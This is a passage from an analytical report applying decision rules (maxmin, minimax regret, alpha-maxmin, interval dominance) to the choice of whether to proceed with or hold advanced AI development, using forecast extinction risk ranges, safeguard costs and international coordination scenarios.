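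Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter, since any option it rules out would also fail the other two rules. According to Troffaes, comparing *n* options with interval dominance takes 2*n* calculations of a lowest or highest value, while maximality takes *n*² − *n*. For ten options, that is 20 calculations instead of 90.

Another repair is to compare the worst cases of two options with each other, and likewise their best cases. Denœux calls this test interval bound dominance, and shows that one option passes it against another exactly when it does at least as well under alpha-maxmin for every alpha. The safeguarded option passes this test against proceeding without safeguards under all three limits.

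Adding the safeguarded option also removes the disagreement between maxmin and minimax regret under the 1.9% limit. This option is the best of the three at every probability in the range, so expected utility, maxmin, alpha-maxmin and minimax regret all select it, whatever the experts' weight or the value of alpha.

Under the 0.78% limit, the safeguard only narrows the disagreement. The safeguarded option beats holding only if the risk is below 1.36%. A government using maxmin or minimax regret would therefore still hold, as would one that averaged the two medians to get 1.69%. A government that combined them using the geometric mean of odds, 1.07%, would now go ahead with the safeguard. The experts' weight, or alpha, above which a government would hold rises from 0.15 to 0.37.

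### How cheap and how effective

If a safeguard removes a share *r* of the risk and costs a share *c* of the value of success, it improves on proceeding without it when

(1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *r*)*p*) > 1 − *p*

For small numbers, this amounts to *r* × *p* > *c*, meaning that the probability of extinction the safeguard removes must be greater than the share of value it gives up. This is hardest to satisfy at the lower end of the range, where there is the least risk to remove. But to beat holding, the safeguard must work well enough at the upper end.

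| What the safeguard must achieve | Share of risk it must remove, if it costs 0.1% | Highest cost, if it removes half the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Beat unsafeguarded proceeding throughout the range | 26% | 0.19% |
| Beat holding throughout, under the 1.9% limit | 40% | 0.41% |
| Beat holding throughout, under the 0.78% limit | 77% | impossible |
| Make interval dominance discard unsafeguarded proceeding | 91% | impossible |

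A safeguard that removes half the risk must cost less than 0.19% for every rule that picks a single option to choose the safeguarded one under the 1.9% limit. A safeguard that costs 0.1% must remove at least 40% of the risk.

Jones offers a way to judge whether that is realistic. Separately from the growth model behind the 1.9% and 4.9% limits, he considers a society that will build advanced AI and has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. The risk left after spending is:

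initial risk × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^*n*]

Here φ is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, ξ is the share of that removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and *n* is the total spent, in years of GDP. Jones sets both φ and ξ to 0.5 as a baseline and tries many other values, because nobody has measured either.

Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. A cost of 0.1% of that value is therefore 0.18 years of consumption, or 1.8% of consumption a year for a decade. With his baseline figures, and with GDP equal to consumption as in his model, spending that much would remove about 6% of the risk. The safeguarded option is assumed to remove 50%, more than eight times as much. In his baseline, no amount of spending could quite halve the risk.

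Jones nevertheless concludes, in his baseline case, that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is too much by his own value of life. The spending totals 1.58 years of GDP, or 0.88% of the value of a remaining life, but reduces the risk by only 0.33 percentage points. The discrepancy seems to come from mismatched units, since he measures spending in ten-year blocks of income but values life in single years.

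If both are in years, the first dollar of spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 1.6%, or 2.4% after Jones's allowance for ageing and discounting. Both thresholds fall between the two groups' medians, so spending of this kind would be justified on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. It would therefore create a new disagreement between the rules without resolving the old one. Jones also tries counting one future generation, which triples the value at stake and lowers the thresholds to about 0.5% and 0.8%, still above the superforecasters' 0.38%.

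This is a problem for the baseline, not for safety spending in general, because cheaper measures may exist. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose a set of US programmes against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the programmes to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their best guess is a cut of 0.5 points, from a starting risk of about 1.85%.

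The cost is about $1,200 per American. Even the smaller reduction would lower each person's chance of dying by about 0.056 percentage points, which is worth about $5,600 if a life is valued at $10 million, more than four times the cost. However, the estimate of the benefit is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds consistent with present evidence, and find it plausible that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. At most $10 billion of the money would go to AI.

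If an AI safeguard cost as little as their best guess implies and removed the same share of the risk, about 27%, proceeding with it would be better than proceeding without it at every probability in the range. But it wouldn't settle whether to proceed under the 1.9% limit, because a safeguard costing 0.012% would have to remove about 37% of the risk to do that. A low cost is enough to justify adding a safeguard to a project that will go ahead anyway, but someone who would otherwise hold would need it to remove a large share of the risk before the project was justified.

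### Acting on an undecided result

A regulator that can't rule out either proceeding or holding can **gather more information**. How much it needs depends on how far each end of the range is from the limit. Suppose both groups interpret a safety test's result in the same way. Under the 1.9% limit, a reassuring result would settle the choice if it were 1.6 times as likely with a safe AI as with one that would cause extinction, because it would lower the experts' 3% to just under 1.9%. An alarming result would have to be just over five times as likely with a dangerous AI as with a safe one to raise the superforecasters' estimate above the limit. Under the 0.78% limit, the ratios are about four for a reassuring result and two for an alarming one.

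If the groups interpret the result differently, the test may widen the range instead, a problem maxmin also faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information can be expected to help someone who uses a single probability.

The encyclopedia also describes "belief inertia", in which a range that starts at 0% to 100% stays there however much ordinary evidence arrives, because someone who starts at 0% or 100% never changes their estimate. A regulator that includes every conceivable estimate to be fair therefore can't expect research to help it decide.

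It can also **fall back on a default**. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, the economist Bewley assumes that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) compare this to criminal law, where a court that can't establish guilt returns "not guilty". Civil courts have no such obvious default, so they must decide which side has the better case.

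With only two options, a default to holding turns interval dominance into maxmin, since the government proceeds only if the worst value of proceeding is above 1. A default to proceeding turns it into alpha-maxmin with an alpha of 0. The default therefore decides every case that the rule leaves open, but it isn't clear which option is the status quo. It could be holding, because society doesn't have advanced AI, or proceeding, because companies are already building more powerful systems and a regulator that does nothing allows them to continue. Since inertia could support either option, the argument for a default to holding has to be that extinction is irreversible.

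A default can even block a safeguard. If unsafeguarded development is the status quo, a regulator using interval dominance will require a safeguard costing 0.1% only if it removes at least 91% of the risk, compared with 26% under maximality. Echenique and colleagues also describe a version in which the new option is judged against a wider set of probabilities than the status quo, as a cautious doctor might demand more of a new treatment than of a familiar one. Here, the safeguard would then have to remove even more of the risk.

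The remaining possibility is to apply a second rule to the surviving options. Gilboa and colleagues use maxmin, but using minimax regret instead could lead to the opposite verdict under the 1.9% limit, so the regulator should name its second rule before it sees the forecasts. If the safeguarded option is available under that limit, maximality is enough as a second rule because it leaves only one option.

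### Should a rule be able to decline?

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that ranges of probabilities lead to paralysis. If a coin's bias is unknown, a bet on heads and a bet on tails could each be worth anything from nothing to the full prize, so a person can't rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that ranges are used partly to represent such cases. That is a good defence of the range as a description of what someone believes, but it is less help to a regulator who has to decide on a licence application.

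Adam Elga's objection concerns decisions made one after another. Someone with no idea of a coin's bias is offered a bet that loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and then a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. On its own, each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so interval dominance allows the person to refuse both.

Elga argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler and others pointed out that at least one can, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Other philosophers think a rule may reasonably permit refusing both. Troffaes notes a further problem, that interval dominance doesn't work with dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a long series of decisions by working backwards from the end. He therefore prefers maximality or E-admissibility for decisions made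 in stages.

In favour of declining, Gilboa and colleagues argue that it is more rational for someone who lacks information to stay silent than to pretend to have it. Troffaes points to a related advantage of the three list-making rules, whose lists never get longer as the range narrows. A person using maxmin usually gets a single answer even in complete ignorance, so the answer alone doesn't show how much she knows.

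There is also some evidence from computer diagnosis and similar tasks. *Learning Reliable Classifiers from Small or Incomplete Data Sets* compared a program that may give several answers with a standard one that must give one. The two did equally well when the flexible program gave a single answer, but the standard program was considerably less accurate on the cases where the flexible program gave several. The flexible program had identified the cases in which a forced answer was least reliable. A hospital can send such patients for further tests while it treats everyone else, but a government deciding about advanced AI has only one case, and developers may not wait for the results of further study.

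## Where the rules agree, where they diverge and which inputs decide

Interval dominance decides between proceeding and holding unless the limit lies inside the probability range, and the other rules can disagree only when the limit lies inside that range. The seven limits below run from 1 in 100 million a year to a one-in-four chance of extinction this century, and two of them lie inside the base range.

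| Limit by 2100 | Expected utility, equal weights | Maxmin | Alpha-maxmin, alpha 0.5 | Minimax regret | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000078% | hold | hold | hold | hold | hold |
| 0.0078% | hold | hold | hold | hold | hold |
| 0.28% | hold | hold | hold | hold | hold |
| 0.78% | hold | hold | hold | hold | undecided |
| 1.9% | proceed | hold | proceed | proceed | undecided |
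| 4.9% | proceed | proceed | proceed | proceed | proceed |
| 26.5% | proceed | proceed | proceed | proceed | proceed |

The two strictest limits are Russell's 1 in 100 million a year and HSE's 1 in a million, converted to risks over 78 years. The 0.28% limit is the break-even risk that Growiec and Prettner calculate for moderate risk aversion, and the 26.5% limit is Jones's break-even risk for an AI that also halves mortality. Pooling the estimates by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.07% instead of 1.69% but changes none of the expected-utility verdicts.

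Under the 0.28% limit, holding is better than proceeding at every probability in the range, even if the superforecasters are right. Under the 4.9% limit, proceeding is better throughout the range, even if the experts are right. Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that decisions should respect such dominance, and says the hard part is choosing among the remaining options. Savage's version of minimax regret is the exception, because it ignores the forecasts and favours holding under all seven limits, including 4.9%.

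The contested band therefore runs from 0.38% to 3% by 2100. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,600 a year. HSE's maximum for the public, 1 in 10,000, is inside the band. Its maximum for workers, 1 in 1,000, is above the band, so every rule would favour proceeding under that limit.

### The rule and the limit

Each rule that always gives an answer amounts to comparing one probability with the limit. Maxmin uses 3%. Equal-weight expected utility, minimax regret and alpha-maxmin with an alpha of 0.5 all use 1.69%, the midpoint of the range.

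*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a similar match for a planner deciding whether to replace a policy of known welfare with one whose welfare lies between two bounds. Minimax regret gives the same choice as expected welfare at the midpoint of the bounds. Under maxmin, the planner keeps the old policy however many people vote for the new one. An analyst who reports three results for proceeding under the 1.9% limit and one against is therefore counting the same midpoint three times.

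Changing the rule can move the probability only between 0.38% and 3%, a factor of about eight. The seven limits span a factor of about 340,000, and Russell's stricter figure of 1 in a billion a year would increase that factor to 3.4 million. Because the limits vary so much more than the probabilities, a government that hasn't chosen a limit will gain little from debating maxmin.

That comparison exaggerates how much the limit matters to any one person, since few people are undecided between all seven. The limits rest on different principles, and someone who accepts one principle has fewer limits to choose from. But even within a single economic model, other inputs can determine the verdict regardless of the rule. Growiec and Prettner's results for immediate extinction cover 75 combinations of risk aversion, growth and discounting. Every cutoff is above 5% when risk aversion is 1 or less,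 and none is above about 0.3% when it is 1.5 or 2. None of the 75 cutoffs falls in the contested band, so the five rules agree in every case.

With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their formula puts the cutoff inside the band when risk aversion is between about 1.28 and 1.47. In Jones's model, with 10% growth and no gain in lifespan, the range is about 2.45 to 6.25. Jones's 1.9% limit assumes risk aversion of 3. At 3.2, the limit would be 1.6%, and minimax regret would switch from proceeding to holding.

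Attitudes to uncertainty may matter more in other fields. In *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015) ranked climate policies by several decision criteria and found that attitudes to uncertainty mattered as much as the discount rate. For AI, with a range as narrow as the base range, these attitudes matter less than the value people place on extra consumption.

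### Moving the ends of the range

Anderson and Zachary observe that a small number of scenarios typically determines the result of a minimax analysis. Here, those scenarios are the two ends of the range. For each end, the next table gives the value at which a verdict would change if the other end stayed fixed. "Midpoint" covers the three rules that use 1.69%.

| Limit | Rule | Verdict now | Changes if the lower end | Changes if the upper end |
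|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | Maxmin | hold | never | falls below 0.78% |
| 0.78% | Midpoint | hold | never | falls below 1.18% |
| 0.78% | Geometric mean of odds | hold | falls below 0.20% | falls below 1.59% |
| 1.9% | Maxmin | hold | never | falls below 1.9% |
| 1.9% | Midpoint | proceed | rises above 0.80% | rises above 3.42% |
| 1.9% | Geometric mean of odds | proceed | rises above 1.20% | rises above 8.95% |
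| 4.9% | Maxmin | proceed | never | rises above 4.9% |
| 4.9% | Midpoint | proceed | never | rises above 9.42% |
| 4.9% | Geometric mean of odds | proceed | never | rises above 41% |

Lowering the **lower end** has little effect. Replacing 0.38% with the 0.088% that Hadshar gives for the best-scoring superforecasters lowers the midpoint only to 1.54% and changes no verdict under maxmin or the midpoint rules. Even a lower end of zero would leave the midpoint at 1.5%.

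The geometric mean of odds, however, halves to 0.52%, so a government that pools the estimates this way would now proceed under the 0.78% limit. Interval dominance would also stop giving a verdict under the 0.28% limit. A sceptic who thinks the superforecasters' estimate is several times too high can therefore change the verdict only by choosing a pooling method that responds to small probabilities, or by giving the experts' estimate very little weight.

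If both ends of the range came from the best-scoring forecasters, the range would be 0.088% to 0.24%, and every rule would favour proceeding under any limit of 0.28% or higher. However, the 0.24% estimate comes from only five experts.

The upper end matters more. Raising it from 3% to 5% moves the midpoint to 2.69%, so minimax regret, equal-weight expected utility and alpha-maxmin at 0.5 all switch to holding under the 1.9% limit. Under the 4.9% limit, maxmin switches to holding by a margin of 0.1 percentage points, and interval dominance becomes undecided.

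One survey of AI researchers gives a figure of 5%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyses the 1,321 answers to its question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question had no end date and also covered futures in which people survive without power, so 5% is a useful stress test but doesn't show that the tournament's 3% was too low. The choice of average matters here too. The mean answer was 16.2%. With that as the upper end, the midpoint would be 8.3%, and minimax regret would favour holding even under the 4.9% limit.

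Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. Using 10% as the upper end of the range would raise the midpoint to 5.19%, which is above the 4.9% limit and so again enough for holding. The models' agreement is a poor reason to make that change. Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so including the models would probably count some human estimates twice.

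The weight on each group could also change as forecasts resolve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, a minister who now weights the groups equally and treats them as rival theories should raise the experts' weight to 90%. The pooled risk would then be 2.74%, above the 1.9% limit, so she would hold. If he hasn't, the experts' weight would drop only to 48% and the pooled risk to 1.63%, which would leave her verdict unchanged.

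### Assuming that advanced AI arrives

The base range includes futures in which nobody builds advanced AI. The follow-up forecasts that assume AGI by 2070 give a range of 1% to 6%. The organisers also asked for forecasts that assume transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous record. Those medians were 1% and 3%. This condition fits Jones's limits of 1.9% and 4.9% fairly well, because they assume that AI raises growth to 10% a year.

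On either assumption the lower end is 1%, so every rule rejects AI under the 0.78% limit, including interval dominance, which was previously undecided. Even a government that trusted only the superforecasters would hold. Under the 1.9% limit, the midpoint is 2% for transformative AI and 3.5% for AGI, so minimax regret favours holding for both.

| Range | Midpoint | Geometric mean of odds | Limits on which the rules can differ |
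|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% to 3% (base) | 1.69% | 1.07% | 0.78%, 1.9% |
| 0.088% to 3% (best-scoring superforecasters) | 1.54% | 0.52% | 0.28%, 0.78%, 1.9% |
| 0.38% to 5% (AI researchers' median) | 2.69% | 1.40% | 0.78%, 1.9%, 4.9% |
| 1% to 3% (transformative AI by 2070) | 2.00% | 1.74% | 1.9% |
| 1% to 6% (AGI by 2070) | 3.50% | 2.48% | 1.9%, 4.9% |
| 0.25% to 12% (AI experts' quartiles) | 6.13% | 1.82% | 0.28%, 0.78%, 1.9%, 4.9% |
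| 0.12% to 20% (2023 groups) | 10.06% | 1.70% | 0.28%, 0.78%, 1.9%, 4.9% |

Minimax regret favours proceeding on only the first two of these seven ranges under the 1.9% limit, and holding on all seven under the 0.78% limit. The last two rows also show that the choice of rule matters more when the range is wide. The last row, which uses the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and worried groups, is best treated as an extreme case because they forecast a broader outcome than extinction.

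How far to move towards the conditional ranges depends on how likely AGI is. In spring 2026, the median expert and median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If that happens, the median expert gives a 75% chance that it will be by 2065. Together, these figures imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065.

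Multiplying 60% by the experts' 6% gives an extinction risk of about 3.6%, before adding any risk from futures without AGI. Under the 1.9% limit, minimax regret switches to holding when the upper end of the range reaches 3.42%, so 3.6% is already high enough. The calculation is rough because the 6% comes from 23 people in 2022, and because the panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and so is easier to meet than the tournament's.

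The assumed speed of AI progress can affect the estimate almost as much as who is forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That is nearly the same factor that separated experts and superforecasters in 2022.

However, changing only the forecast can mislead, because faster progress would probably bring larger benefits too. Jones points out that AI seems most likely to pose an existential risk in the same circumstances where it greatly raises living standards. His model gives a break-even risk of 3.7% for slower growth and ten extra years of life. With that figure, minimax regret would favour proceeding on the AGI range after all, though maxmin would still favour holding.

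### Changing the period

An annual limit adds up to a smaller total when the end date is earlier, but the forecasts shrink by much more. The next table applies two of HSE's annual figures to each of the tournament's three dates.

| Annual limit | By the end of | Limit for the period | Range | Maxmin | Midpoint | Geometric mean of odds | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2030 | 0.08% | 0.0001% to 0.02% | proceed | proceed | proceed | proceed |
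| 1 in 10,000 | 2050 | 0.28% | 0.03% to 1.1% | hold | hold | proceed | undecided |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2100 | 0.78% | 0.38% to 3% | hold | hold | hold | undecided |
| 1 in a million | 2030 | 0.0008% | 0.0001% to 0.02% | hold | hold | hold | undecided |
| 1 in a million | 2050 | 0.0028% | 0.03% to 1.1% | hold | hold | hold | hold |
| 1 in a million | 2100 | 0.0078% | 0.38% to 3% | hold | hold | hold | hold |

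Every rule rejects AI for 2100 if the limit on extinction risk is 1 in a million a year. For 2030, that limit falls between the superforecaster and expert estimates, so a government could proceed if it gave the experts less than about 3.5% of the weight. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, every rule accepts AI for 2030 and rejects it for 2100.

An advocate of proceeding could therefore accurately cite the result for 2030, and an opponent the result for 2100. The 2100 result is more informative about whether to build advanced AI, because systems built before 2030 could cause deaths long afterwards. The 2030 result suits a narrower decision, such as whether to license a system for three years and then withdraw it, provided that withdrawal would end the danger.

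The choice of rule also matters more over a short period, because the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates is much larger for 2030 than for 2100.

### What holding achieves

The verdicts so far assume that holding removes the whole risk, which one country cannot guarantee. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Growiec and Prettner likewise warn that even if the United States solved the problem at home, the attempt would fail without China and others.

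Suppose that a share *s* of the extinction risk remains when a government holds, because others proceed. Holding is then worth 1 − *sp* instead of 1, and proceeding is better if

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 − *sp*

which rearranges to

*p* < *d*/(1 − *s*(1 − *d*))

The right-hand side is the new break-even risk.

| Share of the risk that remains | Original break-even 0.78% | Original break-even 1.9% | Original break-even 4.9% |
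|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| A quarter | 1.04% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Half | 1.55% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Three-quarters | 3.05% | 7.2% | 17.1% |

If half the risk remains, the break-even rises from 1.9% to 3.7%, above the experts' 3% estimate. Maxmin then switches to proceeding, so every rule that always gives an answer gives the same one. The switch happens once the remaining share reaches about 37%.

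Interval dominance still rules out neither option, because their intervals overlap. Holding is now worth between 0.9850 and 0.9981, and proceeding between 0.9888 and 1.0155. Maximality, which compares the options at the same probability, rules out holding.

This adjustment can easily go wrong because it assumes that a government that holds faces the danger from other countries' AI but gets none of the benefits. If half the benefits reached it, perhaps as cheaper medicines, the break-even risk would fall back to about 1.9%. If a quarter did, it would be 2.8%, and maxmin would again favour holding.

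The adjustment also makes sense only for a break-even risk. The original 0.78% is a limit on the danger people can be made to bear, and a second source of danger is no reason to raise it. A regulator wouldn't let a factory release more poison into a river because another factory upstream was already polluting it.

Two governments that reason this way can also create the risk they are worried about. Suppose each of two countries contributes half of the experts' 3%, and each keeps the benefits of its own AI. With a break-even risk of 1.9%, the outcomes for one of them are:

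| This country | The other holds | The other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 1.0000 | 0.9850 |
| Proceeds | 1.0041 | 0.9888 |

Each country does better by proceeding, whatever the other does, but if both proceed, each ends up at 0.9888 instead of the 1 they would get if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Growiec and Prettner describe the race in much the same way. If the experts are right, an enforceable agreement to hold would be worth about 1.1% of the value of the future to each country. If the superforecasters are right, both countries gain by proceeding and neither needs the agreement. The argument that others will proceed anyway is therefore a reason to compare proceeding with an agreement as well as with holding alone.

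Holding also leaves in place other causes of extinction that a successful AI might reduce. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI. Even if AI immediately removed the other 0.62 percentage points, the break-even would rise only from 1.9% to about 2.5%, which is too little to change the choice under maxmin.

### Reporting a verdict

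A report on whether AI passes a limit should let readers replace any input they dispute. For the 1.9% limit, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI causes extinction, leaving fewer than 5,000 people |
| Period | 2022 to the end of 2100 |
| Condition | none, so the forecasts include futures without AGI |
| Range | 0.38% to 3%, final medians of 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts |
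| Limit | 1.9%, a break-even risk for 10% growth and risk aversion of 3, with no longer lives |
| Options | proceed, or hold with no remaining risk from AI |
| Pooling method | arithmetic mean with equal weights, giving 1.69% |
| Verdicts | proceed under equal-weight expected utility, alpha-maxmin at 0.5 and minimax regret; hold under maxmin; undecided under interval dominance |
| Flip points for the weights | hold if the experts' weight, or alpha, is above 0.58 |
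| Flip points for the upper end | minimax regret switches to hold above 3.42%; maxmin switches to proceed below 1.9% |
| Flip point for holding | maxmin switches to proceed if more than 37% of the risk remains |
| Verdicts that rest on one input | maxmin's, which depends on the experts' 3% and would be the same for any lower estimate from the superforecasters |

If officials are also considering proceeding with safeguards, that choice needs its own entry under "Options", because it can end the disagreement under this limit.

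A reviewer could then make these checks:

- Read the original forecasting question, since similar-sounding estimates often concern other outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 10% to 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but it was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *Prioritizing risks from AI* counts an outcome as catastrophic if it has "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which need not involve any deaths. Neither estimate belongs in a range for extinction.
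- Find out whether forecasters were predicting an event or other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after a reader objected that it presented forecasts of what panellists would later say as if they were ordinary probabilities.
- Recalculate the limit for the whole period, and confirm that the forecasts cover the same years and rest on the same assumptions about AGI.
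- Replace each end of the range with the nearest credible alternative. If one replacement reverses the verdict, the report should name that input beside the verdict, as in "proceed under maxmin at 4.9%, provided the upper end stays below 4.9%".
- Change inputs together when the same event, such as rapid AI progress, would affect both the benefits and the danger.
- Ask for evidence about what would happen if the government held. If the report says that other countries would proceed anyway, it should estimate how much of the risk and how much of the benefit would remain, and include an agreement among the options.
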